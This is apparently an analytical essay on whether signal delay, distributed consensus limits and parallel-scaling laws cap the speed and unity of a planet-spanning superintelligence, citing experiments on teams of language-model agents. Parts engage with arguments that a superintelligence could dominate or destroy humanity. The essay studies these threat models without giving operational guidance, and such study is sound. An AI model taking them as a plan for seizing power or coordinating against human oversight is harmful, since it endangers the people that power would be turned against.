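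*Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that in a non-linear system, a small change in one module can have large effects elsewhere, and the modules' influences become hard to separate. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (2015) examines mathematically when a modular system behaves roughly like the sum of its parts, and when feedback between the modules changes their behaviour or makes the whole unstable. The question is pressing in biology because neighbouring layers may run at similar speeds. The layers of a planet-sized mind would run at very different speeds, which favours Simon's approximation. But even if its modules rarely needed distant messages on average, one might detect a mistake in the plan they were all following. The others would need the correction immediately, and any it had not yet reached would continue with the wrong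 plan.

The brain does not prove that minds can meet the condition, because its near-decomposability is an assumption. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes this assumption as fundamental to those sciences. It places systems on a continuum from fully decomposable to fully integrated, and scientists study brain components separately because they assume the brain lies towards the decomposable end.

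How much work can be done locally also depends on the task. Simon considers a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by trial and error takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average, because nobody can tell whether any dial is right until all ten are. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500 attempts, and ten workers in ten cities could each solve one dial and report once.

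### Slack

The reply also relies on slack, in two senses. The first is that many deadlines are far longer than the delay. Sandberg notes that a minute's delay is usually acceptable for an e-mail but not for a frame of video. If a question and its answer take 200 milliseconds, a system can complete 432,000 successive exchanges with the far side of the Earth in a day, but only five in a second. Work that depends on the outside world often has plenty of slack, since faster thinking does not make cells grow faster. The slack disappears when a rival that is just as fast sets the deadline, and Takahashi's argument depends on that situation.

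Slack in the other sense means that a machine can do something else while it waits. Snyder (1999) uses an example from the computer scientist J. T. Schwartz, in which 1,024 machines hold one number each and must find the largest. They compare the numbers in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for ten rounds, and many of the machines are idle for most of that time. If they have 1,024 such problems, they can start each one before the previous one is finished. The average time per answer then falls to a constant that doesn't grow with the number of machines, although each answer still takes ten rounds.

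Valiant (1990) built this idea into a general model of parallel computing. Work proceeds in rounds, and within a round each machine uses only data it held at the start. Messages travel in the meantime, and a check at the end confirms that every machine has finished. If a global exchange takes 200 milliseconds and a local step takes one, each machine needs about 200 steps of independent work per round to stay busy.

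To supply that work, the programmer writes for many more virtual processors than there are real ones, which Valiant calls "parallel slackness". One of his examples works out to about 10,000 virtual processors for 1,000 real ones. When one virtual processor has to wait, the machine runs another. As the machine gets bigger, a growing share of its resources has to go to communication rather than computation. The method also fails for a single chain of dependent steps. Valiant thinks the prospects for converting ordinary sequential programs "look bleak", and a mind whose next thought depends on a distant answer would face the same problem. It could think about other things while it waited, but this would not shorten the wait.

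### How much time a hierarchy saves

A simple model shows how much these remedies can achieve for one chain of thought. Let g be the share of steps that must wait for a global answer. The rest need only local information. Then

mean step time = (1 − g) × local time + g × global time

With a local time of 1 millisecond and a global time of 200 milliseconds, the results are:

| Share of steps that wait, g | Mean step time | Mean step time if local steps were instant |
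|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 1% | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| 10% | 21 ms | 20 ms |
| 100% | 200 ms | 200 ms |

Keeping 99% of the steps local makes the mind about 67 times faster than one that waits at every step, which explains why a hierarchy can make a big system feel quick. But however short local time becomes, the mean step cannot take less than g × global time. With g at 1%, local hardware a million times faster would only shorten the mean step from 3 milliseconds to 2.

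A mind spends more than half its time waiting once g, the fraction of its steps that need global communication, exceeds roughly the local step time divided by the global communication time. If global communication takes 200 milliseconds, that threshold is one step in 200 when a local step takes a millisecond, and one in 200 million when it takes a nanosecond. So hierarchy loosens the limit on speed but does not remove it, and a mind benefits fully from faster local hardware only if g falls in proportion to the local step time.

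Computer designers have already argued about this formula in another setting. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, applied it to a processor with a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When the processor needs data that isn't in the cache, it has to wait for the slower main memory. Wulf and McKee assumed that this happened 1% of the time, and that processors were getting faster by 80% a year but main memory by only 7%. The average wait would then rise from about 1.5 processor cycles in 2000 to almost 99 in 2010. They calculated that once the average wait reached about five cycles, faster processors would no longer make programs run faster.

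Wulf and McKee called their own prediction "probably wrong too", because earlier forecasts of this kind had all failed. One used the speed of light to calculate a limit on computer speeds, but the limit was several orders of magnitude too low because the calculation did not account for integrated circuits.

In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Ertl argues that their main mistake was treating the 1% as fixed. The number of unavoidable trips to main memory depends on how much data a program uses and hardly at all on how many instructions it executes, so a long-running program may spend very little of its time on those trips. Designers can also reduce the number of trips. Successive processors fetched more data per trip, from 16 bytes in Intel's 486 to 128 in the Pentium 4, and programmers rearranged their software to reuse data already in the cache. Ertl accepts that some programs hit the memory wall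 but doubts that all programs eventually must.

The same reasoning applies to a large mind. A message can carry more information without travelling any faster, so a module can request everything it may need at once. It can also keep copies of data it received earlier, follow instructions sent in advance, or predict the answer and discard its work if the prediction was wrong. Some computations need no coordination at all. These methods all lower g. But if a task still requires 1,000 global answers, each depending on the one before, it will take at least 200 seconds, however quick the local steps are.

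If the model is extended to many levels, a mind could grow indefinitely without its average step slowing much, provided it consulted higher levels rarely enough. Suppose each level takes ten times as long to answer as the level below, and the mind consults it one-twentieth as often. Successive levels then add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of a local step to the average, which stays below two local steps however many levels there are. If the mind instead consulted each level one-tenth as often as the level below, every new level would add a whole local step, and with more frequent consultation the average would grow faster still.

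In the favourable case, the hierarchy would keep most of the mind's thinking fast, but distance would still limit how quickly the whole mind could react. With a local step of one millisecond and eight levels above it, the mean step would be under two milliseconds, but the top level would need more than a day to respond. Nobody seems to have measured g for any kind of thinking, so the favourable ratio remains an assumption.

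### A ceiling far above human ability

Another reply accepts that limits exist but holds that they are too far above human ability to matter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. Its online supplement *How smart could a superintelligence get?* claims that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands, if not millions or billions, of times faster than people and that can copy themselves and exchange experiences.

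The lowest of these figures comes from comparing transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about 100 times. If reproducing the effect of one firing took 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, a machine could run a million such sequences a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. The calculation leaves out memory, the bottleneck that Cannell stressed, but it seems reasonable as a claim about what physics allows.

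Even without hierarchy, signal-delay limits would allow a human-like mind running at 10,000 times human speed to span about three kilometres, enough for a large data-centre campus. Only communication with its copies elsewhere would involve much delay, with a reply from the far side of the Earth taking 33 subjective minutes.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh is less sure that the limit is so high. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues against runaway growth in machine intelligence, though Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Besides physical limits such as the speed of light, he mentions limits that emerge from complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person, inferred from an observed relation between brain size and group size in primates. Intelligence might have similar limits. Walsh sees no reason to think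 that humans are close to them, but equally little reason to think that they are far beyond us. Dunbar's number is an awkward example for him, because people cooperate in much larger groups by forming armies, firms and states with several layers, much as Sandberg's hierarchy would suggest.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied point by point to Walsh's objections, though he had earlier made nearly the same ones himself. He agrees that physical and theoretical limits exist but thinks they may be too distant to reach in practice, in which case they would not affect what people observed. He adds that physical constants might change over time, but this does little to support his case because there is no evidence that the speed of light is increasing.

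Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about how much speed matters. Walsh, adapting a remark by Vinge, says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if someone sped it up. The 286 example works because a suitable program already exists and only has to run fast enough, so it doesn't show that speed would give a dog an ability its brain has no program for. Yampolskiy concedes that only an experiment on a simulated dog could settle this.

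Walsh also argues that improvement may run into diminishing returns. If each generation of AI gains half as much as the one before, its intelligence will never get beyond double the starting level. Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., but that series grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. The exchange therefore doesn't settle how high the limit on intelligence is. The transistor comparison is good evidence that the limit on speed is high, but there is no comparable calculation for the quality of thought.

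Delay could limit a mind's unity even if the ceiling on capability is very high, because a thousand separate minds could be far more capable than humanity without being one mind. The supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, cites the Spanish conquistadors to show how a modest lead in technology and planning can bring dominance, but they achieved it without acting as one. Hernán Cortés was weeks of sailing from Spain when he conquered the Aztec Empire, and he had defied the governor of Cuba, who tried to recall him. In 1520 he had to break off the conquest to fight a Spanish force that the governor had sent to arrest him.

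Hierarchy is only a partial answer to the claim about unity, because it works by letting modules act for long periods without knowing what the others are doing. A mind that lowers g to gain speed therefore gives up shared state in the short run. The modules might still have shared goals, but neither Simon's two properties nor the model of step times implies that they would. Simon also applies his theory to empires. He writes that when Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the major units from which he had assembled it, rather than crumbling to dust.

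## Whether the impossibility theorems apply to a real machine

The parts of a large mind will sometimes have to agree on one answer, even if they rarely communicate. The Fischer-Lynch-Paterson and CAP theorems seem to make such agreement unreliable at best. Nobody in the debate disputes the proofs, so the question is whether a real machine meets their assumptions, and what it takes to build one that doesn't.

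### How an adversary keeps a vote open

The proof by Fischer and colleagues works like a game against an adversary who controls the network. The adversary must eventually deliver every message but chooses when, and wins if the machines never decide. Starting from a state where either decision is still possible, the adversary takes the machines in turn and delivers the oldest message waiting for each, perhaps after letting other events happen first. The hard part of the proof is showing that the adversary can always do this while keeping both decisions possible.

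Suppose it did. Then some message m, addressed to a machine P, would fix the outcome whenever it arrived. Because both outcomes are still possible, there must be another event e such that the outcome is 0 if m arrives just before e and 1 if m arrives just after e.

If e happens at a different machine, both orders lead to the same state, because neither machine has received any information about the other's event. One state can't be fixed on both 0 and 1, so e must happen at P. But the adversary can pause P before either event. The other machines have to allow for P having crashed, so they eventually decide without it. The adversary then resumes P and lets m and e happen in whichever order contradicts their decision. A correct protocol never permits this, so the supposition was false, and the adversary can always deliver m while keeping both outcomes possible.

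To keep the machines from deciding, this adversary has to know the state of every machine and time every delivery perfectly, forever. A single lapse may let them decide, and ordinary congestion isn't timed to prevent a decision. Fischer and colleagues' more modest practical conclusion is that every commit protocol has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a delay at one machine can hold up all the others indefinitely.

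### Dropping one assumption at a time

Michael Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983) drops the assumption that machines behave deterministically. In his protocol, the machines exchange votes in rounds, and a machine that sees too little support for either value tosses a coin to choose its next vote. The adversary can't plan around tosses that haven't happened yet. The protocol could still run forever, but the probability of that is zero.

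Three tossed coins all match one time in four. If every round has at least a one-in-four chance of breaking a tie, the chance that the tie survives 50 rounds is below one in a million. But eleven coins match only about once in a thousand tosses, so separate coins suit a small group of machines better than a very large one. Later protocols for larger groups give all the machines a common coin.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) keeps determinism but changes the assumption about time. It assumes that message delays have an upper bound, but the machines may not know it, or it may hold only after some unknown moment. The paper's protocols never produce disagreement, however late the messages are, and they reach a decision once the bound holds, provided a majority of the machines keep working and the others fail only by stopping. A machine that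 doesn't know the bound can start with a short time-out and lengthen it after each failed attempt.

Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) offers a third way around the 1985 theorem, by addressing the difficulty of telling a crashed machine from a slow one. Each machine has a failure detector, a component that lists the machines it suspects of having crashed. The detector may be wrong repeatedly. Consensus is still possible with a working majority if, from some point on, every crashed machine stays on every working machine's list and at least one working machine is on none of these lists. No program could provide such a detector under the conditions of the 1985 theorem, so the method still relies on an assumption about timing, but only in the detector.

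Engineers mostly use the protocols Paxos and Raft, which never produce disagreement and finish once the network behaves reasonably well. As Helland explains in *Standing on Distributed Shoulders of Giants*, they are very likely to reach agreement soon, but nobody can guarantee it within a fixed time because a partner machine might be running very slowly.

These escapes make the task possible, but they require waiting. A mind running a million times faster than a human would experience a one-second time-out as 11.6 days, and it would have to wait that long whenever the system needed to conclude that a machine had crashed. Its designers could shorten the time-out, but the system would then more often give up on machines that were merely slow, and repeat their work.

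### What a partition costs

The CAP theorem forces a choice only during a partition, and even then some sites can lose more than others. Suppose a mind has five sites, every binding decision needs three votes, and a cable fault cuts off two sites. The other three can carry on with strongly consistent data. The two isolated sites can't make binding decisions, but they can handle local matters or act on old information, and they catch up after the repair. Gilbert and Lynch would still count the system as unavailable, because requests to working machines in the smaller group go unanswered. Helland notes that most systems accept this and choose consistency.

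How serious a partition is depends on what the separated parts were doing, which the CAP theorem does not cover. A mind that loses contact with two of its sites for an hour has a serious problem if those sites hold something it needs within that hour. Otherwise, it temporarily loses some processing power.

### Work that needs no agreement

Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain which tasks need coordination in the first place. Hellerstein conjectured the answer in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved a version of it, now called the CALM theorem (for "consistency as logical monotonicity"). A program P is monotonic if more input never makes it withdraw a conclusion:

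if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

Here S and T are sets of facts the program has received. According to the theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" means that the final result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. This is weaker than strong consistency, because reads don't have to return the latest value.

Deadlock detection and garbage collection, two routine jobs in large computer systems, illustrate the difference. A deadlock occurs when programs wait for each other in a circle. Once a machine has found such a circle, no later information can make it disappear, so the machine can report the deadlock at once. Garbage collection means deleting data that nothing refers to any more. A machine that finds no reference to a file must still check with every other machine before deleting it, because any of them may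 hold one.

Pooling discoveries in a large mind resembles the first job. Suppose the mind's parts are looking for compounds that block a certain enzyme, and each part keeps a list of successes and sends its own to the rest. Late messages only add to the list, and any two parts that have received the same reports hold the same list. During a network partition, the parts can keep searching and merge their lists afterwards.

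Allocating a scarce resource is like garbage collection. If the sites in Dublin and Singapore both detect the same 90 megawatts of spare power and each assigns 60, together they have assigned 120. Each assumed there was no other claim, and a single late message can show that assumption to be wrong. Online shops face the same problem with the last item in stock. Hellerstein and Alvaro observe that shops often sell first and, if two people have bought the same item, send the one who misses out an apology and a coupon, though this approach works less well for electricity.

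Another remedy is to give each choice a single owner, who can decide without asking anyone. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) proves a general form of this point. Dublin and Singapore could each own 45 megawatts and negotiate only when one ran short. This saves time but, as is usual with local autonomy, may leave power idle in one place while the other needs it.

Avoiding coordination can make a system much faster even when its processors are close together. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite work on simple databases running on multiprocessor machines, where leading designs could spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination. A design called Anna removed the coordination and ran more than a hundred times faster.

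Nobody has measured how much thinking is monotonic, and there is reason to doubt that most of it is. People constantly draw conclusions from what they have not found, such as that a plan is safe because nobody has spotted a flaw. Designers can reduce the problem by recording each withdrawal as a new fact, so that the record only grows. Amazon's shopping carts do this by keeping one growing set of added items and another of deleted items. But the difficulty returns at checkout, when the system has to work out what is currently in the cart. A mind could likewise collect evidence and objections without coordination, but it would face the same difficulty when it had to weigh them and act.

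### The minimum delay for shared data

None of the escapes so far touches a more basic limit, which holds even if no machine fails and no message gets lost. Jonathan Sandberg and Lipton (1988), in *PRAM*, studied memory that distant machines share, and they showed that

r + w ≥ d

where r is the longest time a read can take, w the longest time a write can take, and d the longest time a message takes to cross the network. (Jonathan Sandberg is not the Anders Sandberg of the latency ratio.)

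For example, suppose only one of the two sites can use the spare power at a time. Each site writes down a claim, then reads the other's record to check for a rival claim. If both start at the same moment and finish in less than d, the time a message takes to travel between them, neither can have heard from the other, so both find no rival claim and take the power. With a single shared record, one claim must have come first, and the site that claimed second should have seen it. Preventing this error requires the write and the read together to take at least d. Between Dublin and Singapore, about 11,200 kilometres apart, that is at least 56 milliseconds through glass fibre.

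A designer has some choice over where the delay falls. Under sequential consistency, the results must match some single order of events that preserves each machine's own order but need not match real time. Reads can then be instant if writes take all the delay, or the reverse. Strong consistency in the sense of the CAP theorem also requires the order to match real time, and Attiya and Welch (1994), in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, showed that this requires longer delays whenever clocks agree only approximately.

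The computer scientist Kleppmann (2015), in *attiya welch at papers we love*, summarises Attiya and Welch's result that no method can guarantee reads faster than u/4 or writes faster than u/2, where u is the uncertainty in message delay. If messages from Dublin to Singapore take anywhere from 56 to 76 milliseconds, u is 20, so reads need at least 5 milliseconds and writes at least 10. Kleppmann finds this result far more interesting than the CAP theorem, which does not address response times. He seems to be right where the argument about large minds is concerned, because that argument is about speed.

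The limit applies only to data that distant machines both read and write, and only if the data must look like a single copy. Sandberg and Lipton proposed a system, PRAM, that drops this requirement and lets copies disagree for a time. They show that standard programming techniques can avoid any ill effects.

### Two generals and common knowledge

Another result concerns common knowledge among the parts of a system. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that no group can gain common knowledge by sending messages over unreliable links. They explain the result with an old puzzle called the coordinated attack.

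Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone, so neither will attack without being certain that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured on the way. General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. B sends back a confirmation, which also arrives, so A knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether the confirmation got through. Each further message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but its sender still can't tell whether it arrived.

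No number of delivered messages can make a joint attack certain. If some number could, there would be a smallest such number. If it were more than zero, the general who sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other would have to attack even if it hadn't. The last message would then be unnecessary and a smaller number would be enough, which is a contradiction. The smallest number can't be zero either, because without any messages B would never have heard of the plan.

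Halpern and Moses show that the same holds if every message arrives but may take any length of time. If links are unreliable, no protocol can guarantee even that when one general attacks, the other eventually will. If every message arrives either instantly or after exactly one second, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second to establish, so the generals never complete the series. The underlying reason, according to *Common knowledge revisited*, is that each participant would have to learn infinitely many new facts.

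This constrains a large mind less than it seems to. If the generals accept a small risk, A can send five messengers by separate routes and attack without waiting for confirmation. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, all five fail only once in 100,000 attempts. If the generals share a clock and delivery within a known time is certain, a message stamped with its sending time becomes common knowledge as soon as that time has passed. Real clocks never agree perfectly, but Halpern and Moses define weaker states that are enough for most joint action, such as one in which everyone learns a fact within a few milliseconds of everyone else.

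They also point out that, strictly speaking, people can't gain common knowledge of anything new, even from an announcement in the same room, because they take it in at slightly different moments. Yet people still hold meetings and fight battles together. A mind spread over many machines would lose only the certainty that it was acting everywhere at exactly the same instant, and few goals seem to require that.

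### A vote across three continents

A worked example shows how much time agreement takes in practice. Suppose a mind has data centres in Dublin, Virginia and Singapore, and they decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. These are the shortest possible delays through fibre at 200,000 kilometres a second:

| Link | Distance | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin–Virginia | 5,500 km | 28 ms | 55 ms |
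| Dublin–Singapore | 11,200 km | 56 ms | 112 ms |
| Virginia–Singapore | 15,500 km | 78 ms | 155 ms |

Real cables take detours and pass through equipment, so actual delays are often a quarter to a half longer.

All three centres vote at the same moment and send their ballots to the other two. If all of them vote yes, Dublin and Virginia each hold two matching ballots after 28 milliseconds, and Singapore does after 56. If Dublin and Virginia disagree, they have to wait for Singapore's ballot, which reaches Virginia last. In every case, all three know the result within 78 milliseconds.

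Separate machines can announce a result without coordinating if no later input can change it. Hellerstein gives the example of an election with three voters. Once two ballots match, a third can't change the result, so each machine can announce it immediately. The machines need to coordinate only if someone wants to close the polls before the result is certain, because closing them rules out results that a late ballot could still have produced. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable choice a commitment, and machines that might choose differently have to make it jointly.

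Suppose Dublin has voted yes, Virginia has voted no, and Dublin has received nothing from Singapore. Dublin, acting as leader, waits 200 milliseconds and then proposes to end the vote and default to "no". Virginia's agreement arrives 55 milliseconds later, making a majority of two. Informing Singapore takes another 56 milliseconds. The total is 311 milliseconds, about four times as long as the slowest ordinary vote, and most of it is the time-out.

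If Singapore's ballot arrives after that, the system ignores it. A new leader can't reverse the decision by mistake, because it would also need the support of two centres, and any two of the three include at least one that recorded the earlier decision. This rule prevents two machines from reaching opposite results when they stop waiting at different moments.

The Fischer-Lynch-Paterson theorem still applies in one respect, because two centres trying to lead could in principle interrupt each other forever. Designers make them pause for random periods before trying again, which uses randomness as Ben-Or's remedy does. If Dublin crashed partway through, Virginia and Singapore would typically need 510 milliseconds to take over, enough for another time-out and two round trips. If two centres failed, the third could only wait for repairs.

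Google's Spanner, a database spread over many data centres, uses Paxos to keep its copies in agreement. *Spanner* (Corbett et al., 2012) reports a day of measurements from the database behind Google's advertising business, which had five copies, three on the east coast of the United States and two on the west. Recording a change took 72 milliseconds on average at a single site and 103 milliseconds when several sites were involved. Reads averaged 8.7 milliseconds.

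These times are similar to those in the three-continent vote, although the distances were much shorter. A round trip between the coasts takes about 40 milliseconds in fibre, and a leader on the east coast could get a majority without waiting for the west. Much of the delay must therefore have come from locks, disks and software, which engineers can improve.

Spanner also shows the extra hardware and delay needed to escape the assumption that machines have no synchronised clocks. Google equipped its data centres with satellite receivers and atomic clocks, which kept the uncertainty about the time to a few milliseconds. Spanner waits out that uncertainty before it makes a change visible. In a test with data centres less than a millisecond apart, the wait accounted for about 5 of the 14 milliseconds a write took.

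### The delay that remains

The example supports Takahashi's concession that waiting usually gets around both theorems. He still sees a ceiling on response speed, and the minimum delay for shared data is a firmer basis for it, because that limit includes a length of time and applies even when nothing fails.

The three-continent vote takes 78 milliseconds because it needs only a single one-way message per link. Each further exchange that depends on the last adds another round trip. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, the vote would feel like 78 seconds, and the vote with the missing ballot like about five minutes. At a million times human speed, they would feel like 22 hours and 3.6 days. The mind would still reach its decision in both cases, and its parts could meanwhile continue any work that was monotonic or that they owned outright.

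Better engineering could reduce the delay by little more than half. A message takes 100 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth through fibre. It would take 67 milliseconds at the full speed of light along the surface, and 42 in a straight line through the planet, if it could be sent that way.

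## How much thinking can be done in parallel

Even if messages between machines were instant, a mind could not start a step before it had the result that the step depends on. How much this slows the mind down depends on p, which in Amdahl's law is the share of the work that can be done in parallel. The two camps disagree about the value of p. The law may understate the gain from extra machines, because a larger mind might take on larger tasks.

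### Fixed tasks and growing tasks

The computer scientist John Gustafson made this objection in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). His group at Sandia National Laboratories had run scientific simulations on 1,024 processors and obtained speed-ups of more than 1,000. They did it by making the simulations larger as they added processors, while the serial part of the job stayed about the same size. If N is the number of processors and q is the share of the parallel run's time that goes on serial steps, then

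speed-up = q + (1 − q)N

Suppose a job takes an hour on 100 machines, with three minutes of serial work and 57 minutes in which all the machines are busy. A single machine would need three minutes plus 57 × 100 minutes, or about 95 hours, so the speed-up is about 95. Amdahl's law gives only 16.8 for 100 machines and a serial fraction of 5%, but that fraction is the serial share of the running time on a single machine. In this job, the serial work takes 5% of the time on 100 machines but only about 0.05% of the time on one, and with that smaller fraction Amdahl's law also gives 95.

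Gustafson's law describes how much a mind can get done by a deadline, while Amdahl's law describes how soon it can finish a particular task. A mind with 100 times the hardware might examine almost 100 times as many possible drugs in an hour. That would make it more capable, but it would still need as long to examine each one.

### When extra machines do harm

Both laws treat coordination as free. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added its cost in what he calls the Universal Scalability Law:

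speed-up = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The first new quantity, α, stands for contention, the time units spend queueing for something only one can use at a time. The second, β, stands for the time they spend staying consistent by exchanging updates with each other. If β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the serial fraction. When β is above zero, the last term grows with the square of N and eventually outweighs the other terms, so the speed-up peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β) and then falls as more units join.

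The table compares the three laws, with a serial share of 5% in each and β set at 0.0005. Gustafson's column is for a job that grows with the number of units.

| Units | Amdahl | Gustafson | Universal Scalability Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95.1 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 19.8 | 1,900 | 0.95 |

The best number of units here is 44. With 1,000 units, most of the gain is lost, and with more than 1,900, the group is slower than a single unit.

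In a large mind, β would represent the overhead of keeping state shared among the units. The speed-up falls steeply because every unit exchanges updates with every other one. If each unit instead exchanged updates with only ten others, the last term would grow in proportion to N, and the speed-up would level off at about 18 without falling. A hierarchy limits communication in this way, but its units no longer all share the same state. The downturn is therefore a much bigger problem for a fully unified mind than for one that is less unified.

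### Which kinds of thinking fit which law

Broad search fits Gustafson's law best. A mind looking for a proof can try many approaches at once, because none depends on another's result. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and more than 99% with 500. Either set, run in parallel, takes about as long as a single attempt.

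Copies of the same mind are not independent, however, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many of a team's members contribute independent evidence. In some cases the estimate shows a hard ceiling, beyond which more agents add nothing new. A mind made of identical copies could reach that ceiling long before it ran out of hardware.

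In Amdahl's law, a long chain of dependent inferences has a low p. Its running time cannot be shorter than its critical path, the longest sequence of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and its critical path is 200 steps long, adding machines can make it at most five times faster. The length of the critical path depends partly on the method, though. A mathematician who guesses a useful halfway result can have one group prove it while another derives the theorem from it. If the guess is right, the critical path may be half as long.

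Joint work on a single plan or a shared codebase fits the Universal Scalability Law, because each change may affect everyone else's work. Most real projects combine all three kinds of work, so "thinking" probably has no single p. Nobody has established general values of α and β either. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) adapt Amdahl's law to teams of AI agents, but they describe this as back-of-envelope reasoning that still needs testing.

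### A direct test with teams of language models

Several research groups have measured how teams of language model agents perform. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a code editor and reading the results before its next step. The agents communicate by messages, so the team is a small distributed system.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had to write 20 short Python functions for a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program that draws images. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The researchers prepared three versions of each job that differed in how many functions relied on earlier ones:

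| Version | Functions in the dependent chain | Independent functions | p | Amdahl's limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, a program divided the functions among the agents in advance and gave each dependent chain to a single agent. Speed-ups followed the order Amdahl's law predicts, with highly parallel jobs gaining most. Even on highly parallel jobs, the teams as a whole fell significantly short of the law's limit, mainly because of those running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short. The median speed-up over all runs with preassigned work was 1.36.

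In the second experiment, the agents chose their own work, and the median speed-up dropped to 0.88, so a typical team took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced functions that teammates had written, and started on functions before the ones they depended on were ready. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three.

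Self-organised teams also sent far more messages, and the number rose with team size. Agents spent whole rounds talking without completing anything. In one run with Gemini on a mixed job, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and an idle agent wrote that it would stand by and cheer its teammates on. As self-organised teams grew, they used more tokens without gaining a greater speed-up.

Self-organisation did help with slow agents. When one agent stalled, others could take over unclaimed work, so the median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds per round, compared with 2.64 seconds when work was preassigned.

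On the highly serial jobs, preassigned teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. That speed-up is close to the limit of 1.2, so better teamwork could hardly have made them faster, though it could have reduced their token use, since idle agents kept sending messages.

These results come from small teams, and the researchers set the dependencies themselves, whereas people working on real projects often discover them only along the way. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens at a given p than about the value of p in ordinary work. The figure of 0.88 may also make the self-organised teams look better than they were, because the researchers repeated runs that hit the time limit and excluded those that kept failing. All 91 repeats were for self-organised teams.

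### When teams give better or worse answers

Amdahl's law concerns speed, but most studies of agent teams measure how often the teams succeed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Some teams had a coordinator, some discussed the work as equals, some combined the two, and some had members who never communicated.

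The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read news and regulation while another studied company filings and a third examined operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every team structure did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

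One of those planning tasks was to make a wall out of a stone called diorite. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and made the wall. A team assigned one member to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The look-up was instantaneous and everyone could already see the inventory, so dividing the job only added messages.

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is a rough guide at best, since their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results not used to fit it.

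Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing power than a single agent. Their results show that splitting a fixed budget can hurt performance. A superintelligence that added machines would increase its budget, and the study doesn't show whether that would hurt performance too.

Discussion can also lower the quality of answers. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four models that talked for four rounds and then voted. On five sets of test questions, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they would have achieved by always following a member who had the right answer. That standard is demanding, and no single model met it either. When the researchers told a team which member was likely to be best on each question, the team beat its best single model on four of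 the five sets. Without that help, teams did worse than their best model on all five, sometimes only slightly.

In a task borrowed from psychology, the teams had to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon, and one member had NASA's expert reasoning. Even teams that knew who the expert was had 82% more error than the expert alone. The other members proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that compromised more did worse. Teams of eight also did worse than teams of four. Human groups, by contrast, usually match an expert once they know who it is.

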